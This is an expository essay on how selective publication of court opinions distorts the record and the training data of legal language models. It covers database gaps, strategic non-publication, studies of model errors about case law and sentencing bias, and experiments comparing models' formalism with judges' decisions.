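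Published and unpublished opinions differ much more in length. Brown and colleagues measured almost 600,000 federal appeal opinions from 1991 to 2017. Unpublished opinions stayed at around 1,000 words on average, while published ones grew until they were more than 4,000 words longer. If 13% of decisions are published and average 5,000 words, and the rest average 1,000, the published ones supply about 43% of all the words. In a training text that included every decision, their share of the words would therefore be more than three times their share of the decisions.

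Many unpublished opinions give almost no reasons, but some are detailed. The Fourth Circuit, for example, did not publish a 34-page opinion with a new analysis of how to calculate lawyers' fees. A developer who dropped all unpublished opinions as empty would lose the detailed ones too.

### When staff make the choice

In many appeals, the choice whether to publish is effectively made before the judges consider the case, although the official criteria suggest that it comes afterward. Brown and colleagues found that some circuits have lawyers on the court's staff screen cases at the start. If the staff think a case needs no oral argument, they may also draft a decision for three judges to approve, and the court almost always leaves that decision unpublished. Judges can overrule the staff at each step, but the initial screening often determines whether a decision is published.

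The screening sometimes follows fixed categories. In the Second Circuit, staff lawyers review every civil appeal with a self-represented party and draft a "summary order", that court's name for an unpublished decision, before the judges see the case. They do the same for many immigration appeals. In the Seventh Circuit, cases with lawyers on both sides generally receive oral argument and a published opinion, while cases without lawyers generally receive neither. These rules explain part of the 2.1% publication rate, regardless of whether a particular appeal was interesting.

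Screening also complicates the comparison between published and unpublished cases, because it affects how much attention a case receives. Richard Posner, a former appeals judge, complained that in cases without oral argument three judges might vote in turn on a staff memo without discussing it. If less attention makes a reversal less likely, two appeals with identical facts could have different chances of success because the court put them on different tracks. The lower reversal rate among unpublished decisions would then be partly a result of the procedure. A model trained on published opinions would learn how courts decide cases that get their full attention, which an appeal by someone without a lawyer may not receive. None of these studies separates this effect from the weakness of the appeals.

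### Decisions that the databases lack

Westlaw and Lexis omit many federal appeal decisions, although lawyers long assumed that they included nearly all of them and that the word "unpublished" had become a technicality. McAlister compared the number of merits decisions that each circuit reported with the number of entries in the databases for the same period. In the year to September 2017, the twelve regional circuits reported 34,045 merits decisions. Lexis had 24,826 entries, Bloomberg Law 24,716 and Westlaw 24,446, so at least 27% of the decisions were missing from each. These commercial databases had little more than half of the decisions from the First and Sixth Circuits. The government's free database had 17,297 entries across all twelve circuits.

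The true gap was probably larger, because some entries were duplicates or procedural orders. A year later, Lexis and Bloomberg Law had more entries than there were merits decisions, while Westlaw had entries for at most 78% of them. Having more entries than decisions does not prove that a database is complete, because the extra entries may be other kinds of orders. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit*, a response to the study, points out that the study relies on summary tables and leaves out the Federal Circuit, a specialised court.

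Commercial databases lack some First Circuit decisions, apparently because the court labels them "judgments" rather than "opinions". A federal law of 2002 requires courts to put all their "written opinions" online, whether or not they are precedent. The First Circuit posts its opinions on its free website, but it issues many other decisions as judgments, which are available only through PACER at ten cents a page. The commercial companies collect the free decisions and do not routinely pay for the rest. Until 2021 a printed series, the Federal Appendix, also carried many unpublished decisions, but even then some appeared in neither the series nor the databases, according to *Judicial Dark Matter* (Varsava, Livermore and colleagues, 2024).

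The national totals don't show whether the missing decisions are all trivial, so McAlister collected a year of judgments from the First Circuit. Of 625 ordinary appeals that the court decided on the merits, 253 were missing from all three commercial databases. About 90% of the missing decisions affirmed the ruling below and none reversed it outright, though 25 vacated it or sent the case back. Nearly half involved appellants without lawyers, compared with less than a third of the court's cases overall. Two-thirds were criminal appeals. The median missing decision was 140 words long, but 30 had more than 500 words.

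One of the longer decisions concerned Antonio Jones, a prisoner who said an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in arm and leg restraints. The First Circuit relied on decisions from other circuits in ruling that a jury could find the officer liable. A lawyer with a similar case who searched the databases for "pepper spray" would not have found the ruling.

The First Circuit may not be typical. But if its pattern holds elsewhere, a developer who adds every unpublished decision from a commercial database would reduce the skew from publication but still have too few affirmances and too few people without lawyers.

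### Routine cases and strategic choices

Judges usually defend non-publication by saying that it applies to routine cases, where settled law gives a clear answer. Much of the evidence supports this. Unpublished decisions are shorter and mostly affirm, and even the Supreme Court's reviews of them offer some support. Brown and colleagues found 122 unpublished opinions that the Supreme Court agreed to review between 2001 and 2018. The Court decided 115 of them on the merits, and in 77 of those the appeals court had applied binding precedent, so the Supreme Court was reconsidering an earlier published ruling.

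The other cases fit less well. Sixteen contained clear errors, and fifteen should have been published under most circuits' criteria because they dealt with a new legal question or materially different facts. These numbers are tiny beside the tens of thousands of unpublished decisions each year, but the Supreme Court hears very few cases and most losing parties never ask it to. Trial courts also seem to publish without much regard to importance. Grunwald cites Olson's survey of lawyers in 330 trial court cases, which found that only 9% of the cases that raised issues of wider importance had led to a published opinion.

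Some courts have chosen which opinions to publish for reasons unrelated to the law. In the 1990s, the Illinois Supreme Court limited how many opinions the state's intermediate appeals courts could publish each year. According to a study by Huang and Narechania (2015) that Grunwald describes, one of those courts then published fewer of its reversals, to avoid suggesting that trial judges were wrong more often than right. Reversals fell to the same share of its published opinions as affirmances. A model trained on those opinions would learn a reversal rate that the judges had chosen partly for appearances.

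Judges may also leave a decision unpublished because they disagree with one another. In 2008, a Second Circuit panel that included Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice, ruled against white firefighters who said the city of New Haven had discriminated against them by discarding the results of a promotion exam. The case raised new constitutional questions and oral argument lasted more than an hour, but the panel decided it in 162 words, in an unpublished order. Another judge on the court learned of the case from a local newspaper, and the Supreme Court eventually reversed the decision. The *New York Times* reported that the panel had used the short order to find common ground, while Sotomayor said that existing precedent had fully answered the questions.

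A judge who dislikes a result may agree not to dissent if the majority agrees not to make the decision a precedent. Grunwald calls this kind of bargain strategic publication. Patricia Wald, a former D.C. Circuit judge, wrote that she had seen colleagues make such bargains.

To look for the practice, Grunwald compared the Third Circuit's three-judge panels by the party of the president who appointed each judge. The court appears to assign judges and cases to panels at random, so the cases should be similar on average. Panels with three Republican appointees published 21.6% of their decisions, while panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee published 15.1%. Panels with a majority of Democratic appointees published about 17.5%, whether or not they included a Republican appointee. Of the eleven Republican appointees with enough cases for comparison, ten published more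 often when they sat with two other Republican appointees than when the panel included one Democratic appointee.

Two other explanations fit the numbers poorly. The publication rate does not keep falling as the number of Democratic appointees on a panel rises, as it should if they were less inclined to publish. If mixed panels reversed less often, they would have fewer decisions worth publishing, but the affirmance rates were almost the same (77.4% and 78.0%). Grunwald suggests that panels with a Republican majority had more to fear from a dissent because Democratic appointees held most of the seats on the full court, which can overturn a panel's decision. The data were insufficient to test this.

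There are two reasons to be cautious about Grunwald's finding. Two earlier studies, on labour and asylum cases, found no statistically significant link between a panel's politics and publication, though their samples were too small to rule one out. Grunwald also took the decisions from the government database, which McAlister found had the poorest coverage. In 2017 it had at most two-thirds of the Third Circuit's merits decisions. If coverage was similar in the earlier period, the missing decisions could have changed the rates.

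The effect of panel composition, if it is real, is smaller than the effect of the outcome. In Grunwald's regression, replacing one Republican with a Democrat on an all-Republican panel lowered the chance of publication by 6.4 percentage points, while an affirmance lowered it by 28.8 points. The official account therefore explains more of what courts publish than strategic publication does. But strategic publication is harder to correct, because it hides cases on which judges disagreed, and a short unanimous order contains no sign of the disagreement. It could also make the law look more partisan than it is, since like-minded panels would write a larger share of the precedents on contested questions.

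Whether an opinion is published also seems to depend on who wrote it. *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (Varsava, 2024) found that federal appeals courts are more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges, with other factors held constant. Opinions by women and Black judges also receive fewer citations. These gaps suggest that publication depends on more than how routine a case is, but the study's controls may be incomplete, because courts could give different judges different kinds of case in ways the data do not record.

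Varsava and colleagues examined whole panels in decisions reported between 2001 and 2017. Women took part in fewer reported decisions than men on average, and panels with two women were rarer than the number of women on the courts would predict. The researchers consider selective reporting the most likely cause, but this is an inference because the study covers only reported decisions. Both studies suggest that a model learning legal reasoning from opinions gets less of its material from women and Black judges than their numbers on the bench would imply.

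## What legal models learn from the visible cases

Gaps in the court record skew a legal model only if its training text has the same gaps. Developers usually use whatever text a court, library or website offers in bulk, and some of those sources hold many unpublished decisions. The skew therefore varies by court and area of law.

### What the main legal datasets contain

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text, mostly American, for training language models. The largest of its 35 sources is CourtListener, a free website that gathers decisions from federal and state courts. The dataset includes every opinion in CourtListener's collection, more than three million documents, so a model trained on it is trained on many unpublished opinions as well as published ones. But a free website has trouble collecting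 decisions like the First Circuit judgments that McAlister found only in the courts' paid system. The dataset also includes court papers filed since 2018, but these come from an archive that relies largely on people sharing documents they have paid for, so a routine appeal that nobody looked up is unlikely to be there.

Privacy rules produce a sharper contrast between two kinds of government appeal. The Board of Veterans' Appeals releases its decisions without names, and the Pile of Law has hundreds of thousands of them. In each one a veteran seeks more benefits, and the dispute is usually about how severe a disability is or whether military service caused it. The Justice Department keeps immigration applications private, and the Pile of Law has only an official series of precedents for immigration appeals. It has more than 370 veterans' decisions for every immigration decision. A model could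 learn from this collection how ordinary disability claims end, but it would see only the few immigration appeals that officials chose as guides for later cases.

Other widely used datasets have different gaps:

| Dataset | Contents | Unpublished or routine decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | US opinions, court filings, agency decisions, statutes and contracts | Many, but very few for immigration |
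| CourtListener | Opinions of US federal and state courts | Many, where courts make them easy to collect |
| Caselaw Access Project | Harvard Law Library's scans of printed US law reports | Only those that a printed series included |
| Cambridge Law Corpus | UK judgments | Many, including employment tribunal judgments |
| CAIL2018 | About 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases | Many, except those that courts did not post online |

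The UK Employment Tribunal is the first to hear disputes between workers and employers, and its judgments do not bind later tribunals, so its record is not a selection of precedents. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses 13,253 of these judgments, drawn from a dataset linked to the Cambridge Law Corpus. The judgments decided 33,158 claims. Workers won 39.5% of these and lost 48.8%, and the rest had procedural or other outcomes. The main filter is probably settlement, which removes disputes before a tribunal rules. The judgments' wording can give away the result, which is a drawback in training data, but they include far more everyday disputes than a collection of precedents would.

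### The Supreme Court as a benchmark

A dataset can also be almost complete and still be badly selected. The US Supreme Court publishes an opinion in nearly every case it hears, so a collection of its rulings has few gaps. But the Court chooses its cases, and the justices have little reason to take one only to confirm that the lower court was right. In recent decades the petitioner, the side asking the Court to overturn the ruling below, has won roughly two-thirds of the time. A program that always predicted a win for the petitioner would be right equally often, so a model that scored 70% on the same cases would be only slightly better.

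The same program would be right only about one time in seven in the regional federal appeals courts, which reverse in 13% to 14% of their decisions. A model that had learned the Supreme Court's reversal rate would start with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of reversal, roughly 13 times the true odds of about 0.16 to 1 in an ordinary appeal.

Lowering every forecast by the same factor would correct the average but not what the model had learned about the reasons for reversal. The Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts disagree about a legal question. Ordinary appeals more often fail for procedural reasons, such as a missed deadline or an argument not made at trial, and the Court rarely takes those cases. A model trained on its rulings would therefore see few such appeals. It could treat a plausible legal argument as a sign of likely success, even when a lower court would reject the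 appeal without considering the argument.

### How well models know different cases

Even when a decision is in the training text, a model may retain little about it. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. They drew 5,000 published cases from each of the three federal court levels and asked 14 types of question, such as who wrote the opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed, and what it held. On the questions with a known answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

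The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on trial court cases. Part of this gap comes from the questions. A citation to the Supreme Court's reports reveals which court decided the case, whereas a citation to a trial court leaves 94 possible courts. Questions about an opinion's content allow a fairer comparison. Dahl and colleagues asked each of these twice and counted contradictory answers as errors, which gives a minimum for the true error rate. GPT-4 gave contradictory answers about the central holding in 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals and 77% of trial court cases, with 100 cases at each level. It clearly did better on Supreme Court cases, but it did not do consistently better on appeals than on trial court cases.

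Prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues ranked its cases by their position in the citation network, and errors fell steeply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. Among the federal appeals courts, for reasons Dahl and colleagues do not explain, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential and it publishes an unusually large share of its opinions.

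The models' answers to one question showed a distorted base rate. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, they named a few justices far more often than those justices had written opinions. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, both from the nineteenth century. All four models were wrong about half the time on whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed, so they did not know the outcomes of appeals well enough for a similar comparison. A model can learn a general reversal rate without remembering individual results, so these errors do not show whether it would overestimate the chance of reversal in new appeals.

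Every case in the study came from printed reports of published opinions, so the results show only that models were more accurate about prominent published cases than about obscure published ones. They would probably be even less accurate about unpublished cases, but Dahl and colleagues did not test any.

#### Differences between places

The quality of a model's legal knowledge also depends on where the user lives. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts and removed any sign of where they came from. They then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for a relevant law and a summary of it. Two lawyers checked the answers and found an error in the summary in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

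Almost all the laws in these answers were statutes or regulations, and only 1.4% were court decisions. Selective publication cannot explain the differences, because statutes are public everywhere. Repetition is the more likely cause, since a law that appears on more websites gets more weight in training. Curran and colleagues suggest this explanation, although they could not inspect the training data. Their Sydney results support it. When the models cited Australia's national employment statute, 39% of the answers contained an error. When they cited the tenancy statute of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, all 32 answers contained one.

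California also organises its law into fewer statutes, which might make the right one easier to find. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the models made fewer errors for London than for Sydney.

#### Newer models

Later models draw on a wider range of cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, on the same 92 drafting prompts. GPT-3.5 relied on landmark cases. The median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o version with the widest range. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, though *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that the share was higher for GPT-5.1.

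A case with 105 citations is still far more visible than a typical unpublished appeal, which later opinions rarely cite. The newer models' knowledge has therefore extended from famous cases towards ordinary precedents, but this does not show that they know cases cited less often.

Demir tested models available in October 2026 on CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from US court opinions. Each item is a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model must pick that case's holding from five options. When the passage was cut to just the citation, the strongest models still chose correctly in about three of four items, whereas random guessing would get one in five. The models have evidently learned a good deal of case law. But CaseHOLD includes only cases that a later court cited and summarised, so it covers the cases most likely to be discussed in a model's training data.

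A second version of the test gave a more worrying result for routine appeals. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, and added an option saying that none of the holdings was right. Six general language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these altered items. Most were small, cheap models using little reasoning, so stronger models may do better. The same problem could affect a person whose appeal resembles no well-known precedent, if the model applies the nearest published case instead of flagging that there is no good match.

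Models are also less reliable on precedents than on statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that models got wrong or invented 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned in their answers, and 14.8% of the statutes. This fits the idea that repetition helps, since a country's main codes appear in far more texts than any single ruling, but other differences between precedents and statutes could also explain the gap.

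### Sentencing and selective disclosure in China

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judge cases rather than how well they recall them. It gave 16 models the facts of Chinese criminal cases, drawn from 1,100 real court documents, and asked for a sentence. It then changed one detail at a time that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex. Of the 15 models tested with randomness set to zero, 14 showed more bias than chance would explain.

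Some of the models' biases matched those that earlier research had found among human judges. Where a defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient to women, and where household registration mattered, they were harsher to people registered in rural areas. The models may have learned these patterns from the court record, but it cannot be the only source of their biases, because they also reacted to details that Chinese judgments do not usually mention, such as sexual orientation.

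The level of the court was one of the details that most often changed the sentence, as Hu and colleagues had suspected it might be. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model trained on court documents could come to associate a higher court with a longer sentence, even when the crime is the same. This would be the kind of false association that selection can create. The test shows that the models respond to the name of the court, but not whether they learned this from the mix of cases each court hears.

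Chinese courts had more freedom to choose which judgments to disclose before 2014, when a national rule began requiring them to post most judgments online. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without cases filed before that year, and the main results held. This is a sensible check on the test cases, but selective disclosure was unlikely to have caused the biases they measured, because they compared each case with altered copies of itself. Any difference in sentence therefore came from the alteration. Disclosure could still have affected which crimes the sample included.

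The check also doesn't change the training data. It removes cases from before 2014 from the test, but the models had already learned from whatever Chinese legal text was available, including judgments from those years. Henderson and colleagues note that some types of Chinese cases remain closed to the public. To find out how selective disclosure affects a model, researchers would have to change its training data.

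The models were also far too harsh. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many must have been several times too long. Serious crimes get more attention in news and commentary, which might have skewed the models toward long sentences. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and a model trained on little material about Chinese sentencing could make the same mistake.

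### The missing experiment

No study appears to have compared the same model's forecasts for published and unpublished appeals. *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI*, by Sargeant and Magnusson, surveys the kinds of bias in case law and their sources, but it does not measure how much of that bias a particular model has learned.

Simply comparing published and unpublished appeals would be misleading, because courts decide whether to publish partly based on the result. In the invented court with 1,000 similar appeals, a perfect forecaster would give each one a 9.1% chance of reversal. That forecast would look much too low for the published appeals, 30% of which were reversals, and too high for the unpublished ones, of which 6% were. A model could therefore seem too optimistic about unpublished appeals without having learned anything false.

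A better test would use a random sample of all the appeals that one circuit decided on the merits, including those available only through PACER. The decisions should be more recent than the models' training data, so that no model could have read the result. Each model would receive the briefs and the ruling under appeal and estimate the chance of reversal. If the court reversed about 14% of the time, a sample of 400 appeals would measure that rate to within 3 or 4 percentage points. An average forecast of 30% would then show that the model greatly overestimated the chance of reversal.

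This would measure the error but not identify its cause, since learning to encourage users could also make a model overoptimistic. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers could train one copy of a model on 5,000 published appeals and another on 5,000 appeals drawn at random from the same court and years, with the same kinds of document as input. Both copies would then forecast the 400 test appeals.

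If the forecasts of the copy trained on published appeals were higher by a constant amount in log-odds, selection would have distorted only the base rate. If the two copies' rankings of the appeals differed more than retraining the same model would cause, selection would also have changed what they learned about the facts. Researchers could look for specific false associations by changing one detail in the test cases, as Hu and colleagues did. For example, researchers could add that an appellant had a lawyer and see which copy's forecast changed more.

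The main obstacle is probably getting the documents. Briefs and lower-court rulings for more than 10,000 appeals would be expensive to buy from PACER, and handwritten filings from people without lawyers would need careful transcription. The test of existing models needs only 400 appeals, so it would be much cheaper.

### Should models learn mainly from precedents?

Many lawyers would object that legal models ought to learn from published opinions. Courts choose them to guide later cases, and no federal circuit treats an unpublished opinion as binding. Adding thousands of one-paragraph orders would teach a model little about the law and might teach it some mistakes, since some unpublished opinions contain clear errors. If courts tend to publish close cases, published opinions may also be the best evidence of where the line between winning and losing falls.

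Dahl and colleagues accept part of this argument. They find it encouraging that models are most accurate about the most authoritative cases, but point out that few disputes reach the Supreme Court. Most people might gain more from a model that was accurate about cases in their local trial court.

The objection is convincing for a model that drafts briefs or explains the law, but less so for one that forecasts results, because learning a rule doesn't teach a model how often judges find that ordinary facts satisfy it. For example, federal appeals courts can overturn many trial rulings only if the judge abused their discretion. A model can learn that rule from a single precedent, and close cases may show where the line is, but advising someone with an everyday complaint about a trial judge also requires knowing how rarely such complaints succeed. Reversals make up a much larger share of published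 appeal decisions than of unpublished ones, so a model trained only on published cases will overestimate how easy the standard is to meet.

Some rules give judges so much freedom that precedents are little help in predicting the result. When separated parents in France disagree about where a child should live, the law lists considerations such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities. It doesn't specify how much each one counts, so nobody could work out from the statute how often each parent receives custody. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models on 18,937 appeal rulings in such disputes. The mother received custody in 67% of them, the father in 22% and both parents in the rest.

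Zambrano also trained separate models on the past rulings of individual judges. The best of these scored 92.9% on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on many judges' rulings scored 82.6%, even with 20 to 100 times as many examples. The information about each case came from the rulings themselves, whose wording may have hinted at the outcome, so both scores could be too high. Even so, the gap suggests that judges weigh the same considerations differently, and that a model needs many of a judge's ordinary rulings to learn how that judge weighs them.

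Records of routine cases can have gaps too. Zambrano acknowledges that the French database may be incomplete, but finds unbroken sequences of decisions for most judges and concludes that the gaps are not systematic. The unbroken sequences make it unlikely that whole periods are missing, but a forecasting model would also need the missing rulings to have the same mix of outcomes as the rest, which the sequences do not show.

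## What published opinions leave out about how judges decide

Even if every opinion were published, the record would leave out part of how judges decide. A judge normally settles on a result first and then writes the opinion to justify it. The opinion leaves out influences the judge would rather not admit or hasn't noticed, and it may give little space to facts that favour the losing side.

Legal scholars have long argued about how much judges leave out of their opinions. Formalists hold that judges decide, or at least should decide, by applying the stated rule. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to sympathy, politics and their own sense of what is fair. Published cases are poor evidence for either side, because no two have the same facts and an opinion contains only the reasons the judge chose to write down. In an experiment, researchers can change one detail of a case and see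 whether the decision changes.

### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army the commander had supplied. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that the help was "specifically directed" at those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction because it did not require this proof, while the others received one that required it and so supported reversal.

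The defendant also varied. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn treated this difference as legally irrelevant, although a judge might think remorse bears on what a defendant intended. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same facts, briefs and statute, but summarized the trial judgment and the precedent because they were too long to include in full. They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table, calculated from the figures in their paper, shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

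| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the conviction 93% of the time for the unsympathetic defendant and 56% of the time for the sympathetic one. They did not follow precedent, and upheld the conviction somewhat more often when the precedent supported reversal. GPT-4o upheld it 98% of the time when the precedent supported the conviction and 76% of the time when it supported reversal, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. The students' decisions were much closer to GPT-4o's than to the judges'.

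Only about eight judges decided each version, so the judges' percentages are rough. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so even a strict formalist could have declined to follow it. The 100 runs of one model show how consistent that model is, whereas the 31 judges each bring a different career and set of beliefs.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in most runs even when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned from its training text that most appeals fail. They add that students may not realise this because law courses dwell on difficult or path-breaking cases in which the appeal succeeded. If that is right, the students had the distorted sense of how often appeals succeed that one might expect in a model trained on published opinions, and GPT-4o did not. The seriousness of the crimes could also explain why GPT-4o tended to uphold convictions.

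Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It forecast 17 or 18 votes for the conviction in every version. That is close to the real judges' overall rate of 74%, but the forecasts missed how much the judges' rate varied between versions, from 40% to 100%.

### What the judges wrote

Each judge also wrote a short explanation, and none of the explanations mentioned sympathy. Precedent appeared in 61% of the judges' explanations and 99% of GPT-4o's, and the statute appeared in 34% and 76%. Anyone who read only the judges' explanations would conclude that they had decided on ordinary legal grounds.

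For this reason, Posner and Saran doubt that fine-tuning on published opinions would teach a model to take sympathy into account. A model could still learn from the results of cases that sympathy matters, if its input described the defendants. A classifier trained on thousands of complete case files might find that remorseful defendants win more often, even if no judge had ever said so. But most legal models learn from the opinions themselves, and a judge who feels sympathy may leave out the details that caused it. A model trained on such opinions would have little chance of learning that sympathy affected the decisions.

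Instructions did not make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good conduct in its explanations but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time in the version where sympathy and precedent conflicted, and gave moral and policy reasons for the existing rule. Sympathy affected its decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges, but they report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

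The result mostly held for other models. In 12 of 14 further tests, covering six more models and two other settings of GPT-4o, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were both GPT-4.1, at different settings. A few models that could read the full documents did favour the sympathetic defendant, and Posner and Saran suggest that summarising may have removed the relevant details from what GPT-4o read. This seems unlikely, because those details were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

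### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes are an unusual subject for a US judge, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) also repeated a second experiment, which involved a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2024) had given 61 federal judges a case about a passenger who was severely injured in a car accident. A court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law would limit this part of the award to $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. Each judge had to decide which state's law applied.

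Some judges decided an imaginary case in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest decided one in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

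GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, reached the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct in all 200 runs. The judges reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges' results look less random when divided by what the law required:

| Court | Law required | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Full damages | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
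| Wyoming | Capped damages | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Full damages | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Capped damages | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Across both courts, judges chose Nebraska law, which allowed full damages, in 70% of the cases where the law called for it and in 68% of those where the law called for Kansas law. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down damages caps of this kind, so the view is not eccentric. But the sample is too small to confirm that it explains the judges' choices.

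The judges' explanations give little sign of such a motive. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose full damages when the law, on Klerman and Spamann's reading, required the cap. None of them mentioned the cap. An earlier run of the experiment with GPT-4o produced 21 decisions with the same mistake, and seven of them mentioned the cap. In Wyoming, both judges who avoided the cap openly relied on an exception for public policy. Wyoming's firm rule may have forced them to explain themselves, while South Dakota's looser standard may have let judges reach the same result without comment. But two judges are very few to go on, and some of the South Dakota rulings were probably plain mistakes, since nine of the 17 judges looked at where the parties lived after the accident instead of when it happened.

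Posner and Saran also doubt that all the South Dakota rulings were wrong. The standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury, and the materials contained arguments for giving that place more weight. If a reasonable judge could choose either state, the 52% figure understates how well the judges followed the law. Ten of 13 judges followed the Wyoming rule, which leaves less room for argument.

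Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, followed the law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs and GPT-4o in 90%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in only 50%, slightly below the judges' rate.

### Guardrails or the official story

Posner and Saran offer two main explanations for the models' formalism. One is that developers build in limits on the models' behaviour, including something like a rule that judges must respect the law. The other is that models learn the "official story" of judging from their training text. Judges' opinions, textbooks and civics lessons mostly describe judges as applying the law, not making it. The training text also includes realist scholarship, but far less of it.

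If a model's formalism comes from the selective record in published opinions, training it on more candid accounts of judging might reduce that formalism. If guardrails are the cause, the same accounts might have little effect, because the developer's later training would still steer the model back to the rule.

The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers tested finished commercial models, which had been through both pretraining and post-training. Under either explanation, such a model would follow precedent and ignore sympathy. The attempts to change GPT-4o's behaviour do not help much. When told to be a realist, it defended the existing rule, which could come from the official story or from a guardrail. When Posner and Saran asked it to decide a case unethically, it objected and then complied, adding disclaimers. That looks more like a guardrail, but the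 request concerned ethics more than law.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. If the pretrained version already ignored sympathy, guardrails could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also continue pretraining two copies, one on published opinions and the other on judges' memoirs, interviews and realist scholarship, then give both the same post-training.

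The second experiment also has a simpler possible explanation. The prompt asked which state's law applied and supplied the relevant authorities, so a model might get the answer right just by reading carefully. The strongest reasoning models did best, which fits this explanation. Not every model was purely formalist, either. GPT-4o and two Llama models leaned away from the damages cap, and Posner and Saran suggest that the models' training text may have contained the view that caps are unfair.

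### Is formalism a gain or a loss?

Formalists argue that people can plan around rules that judges apply consistently, and that elected legislators, not judges, should decide when a rule needs to change. A formalist could cite a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Posner and Saran discuss. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also weighed the seriousness of the charge and public safety. A statistical model that predicted this risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. But few legal questions have a single measurable answer like this one, and most states tell judges to weigh several factors when setting bail.

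Realists answer that rules sometimes produce results almost nobody would defend, and that judges keep the law tolerable by bending the rules. Judges also disagree, as Zambrano found in French custody cases, and their disagreements can expose a bad rule. If many courts used the same formalist model, they would all apply a bad rule the same way.

Posner and Saran lean towards the realists, mainly because GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students'. They argue that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be worse at most of a judge's work, such as managing a trial or assessing a witness, and still follow precedent more closely on one narrow question.

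A more serious problem with making a model copy real judges is that, if the judges in the first experiment are typical, the model would have to decide partly on sympathy and then write reasons that never mention it. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge. A formalist model at least gives reasons that fit its decisions, though this doesn't prove that those reasons produced the decisions. Posner and Saran found no mismatch in GPT-4o's 100 explanations, whereas three of the 31 human judges voted to reverse after giving reasons to affirm.

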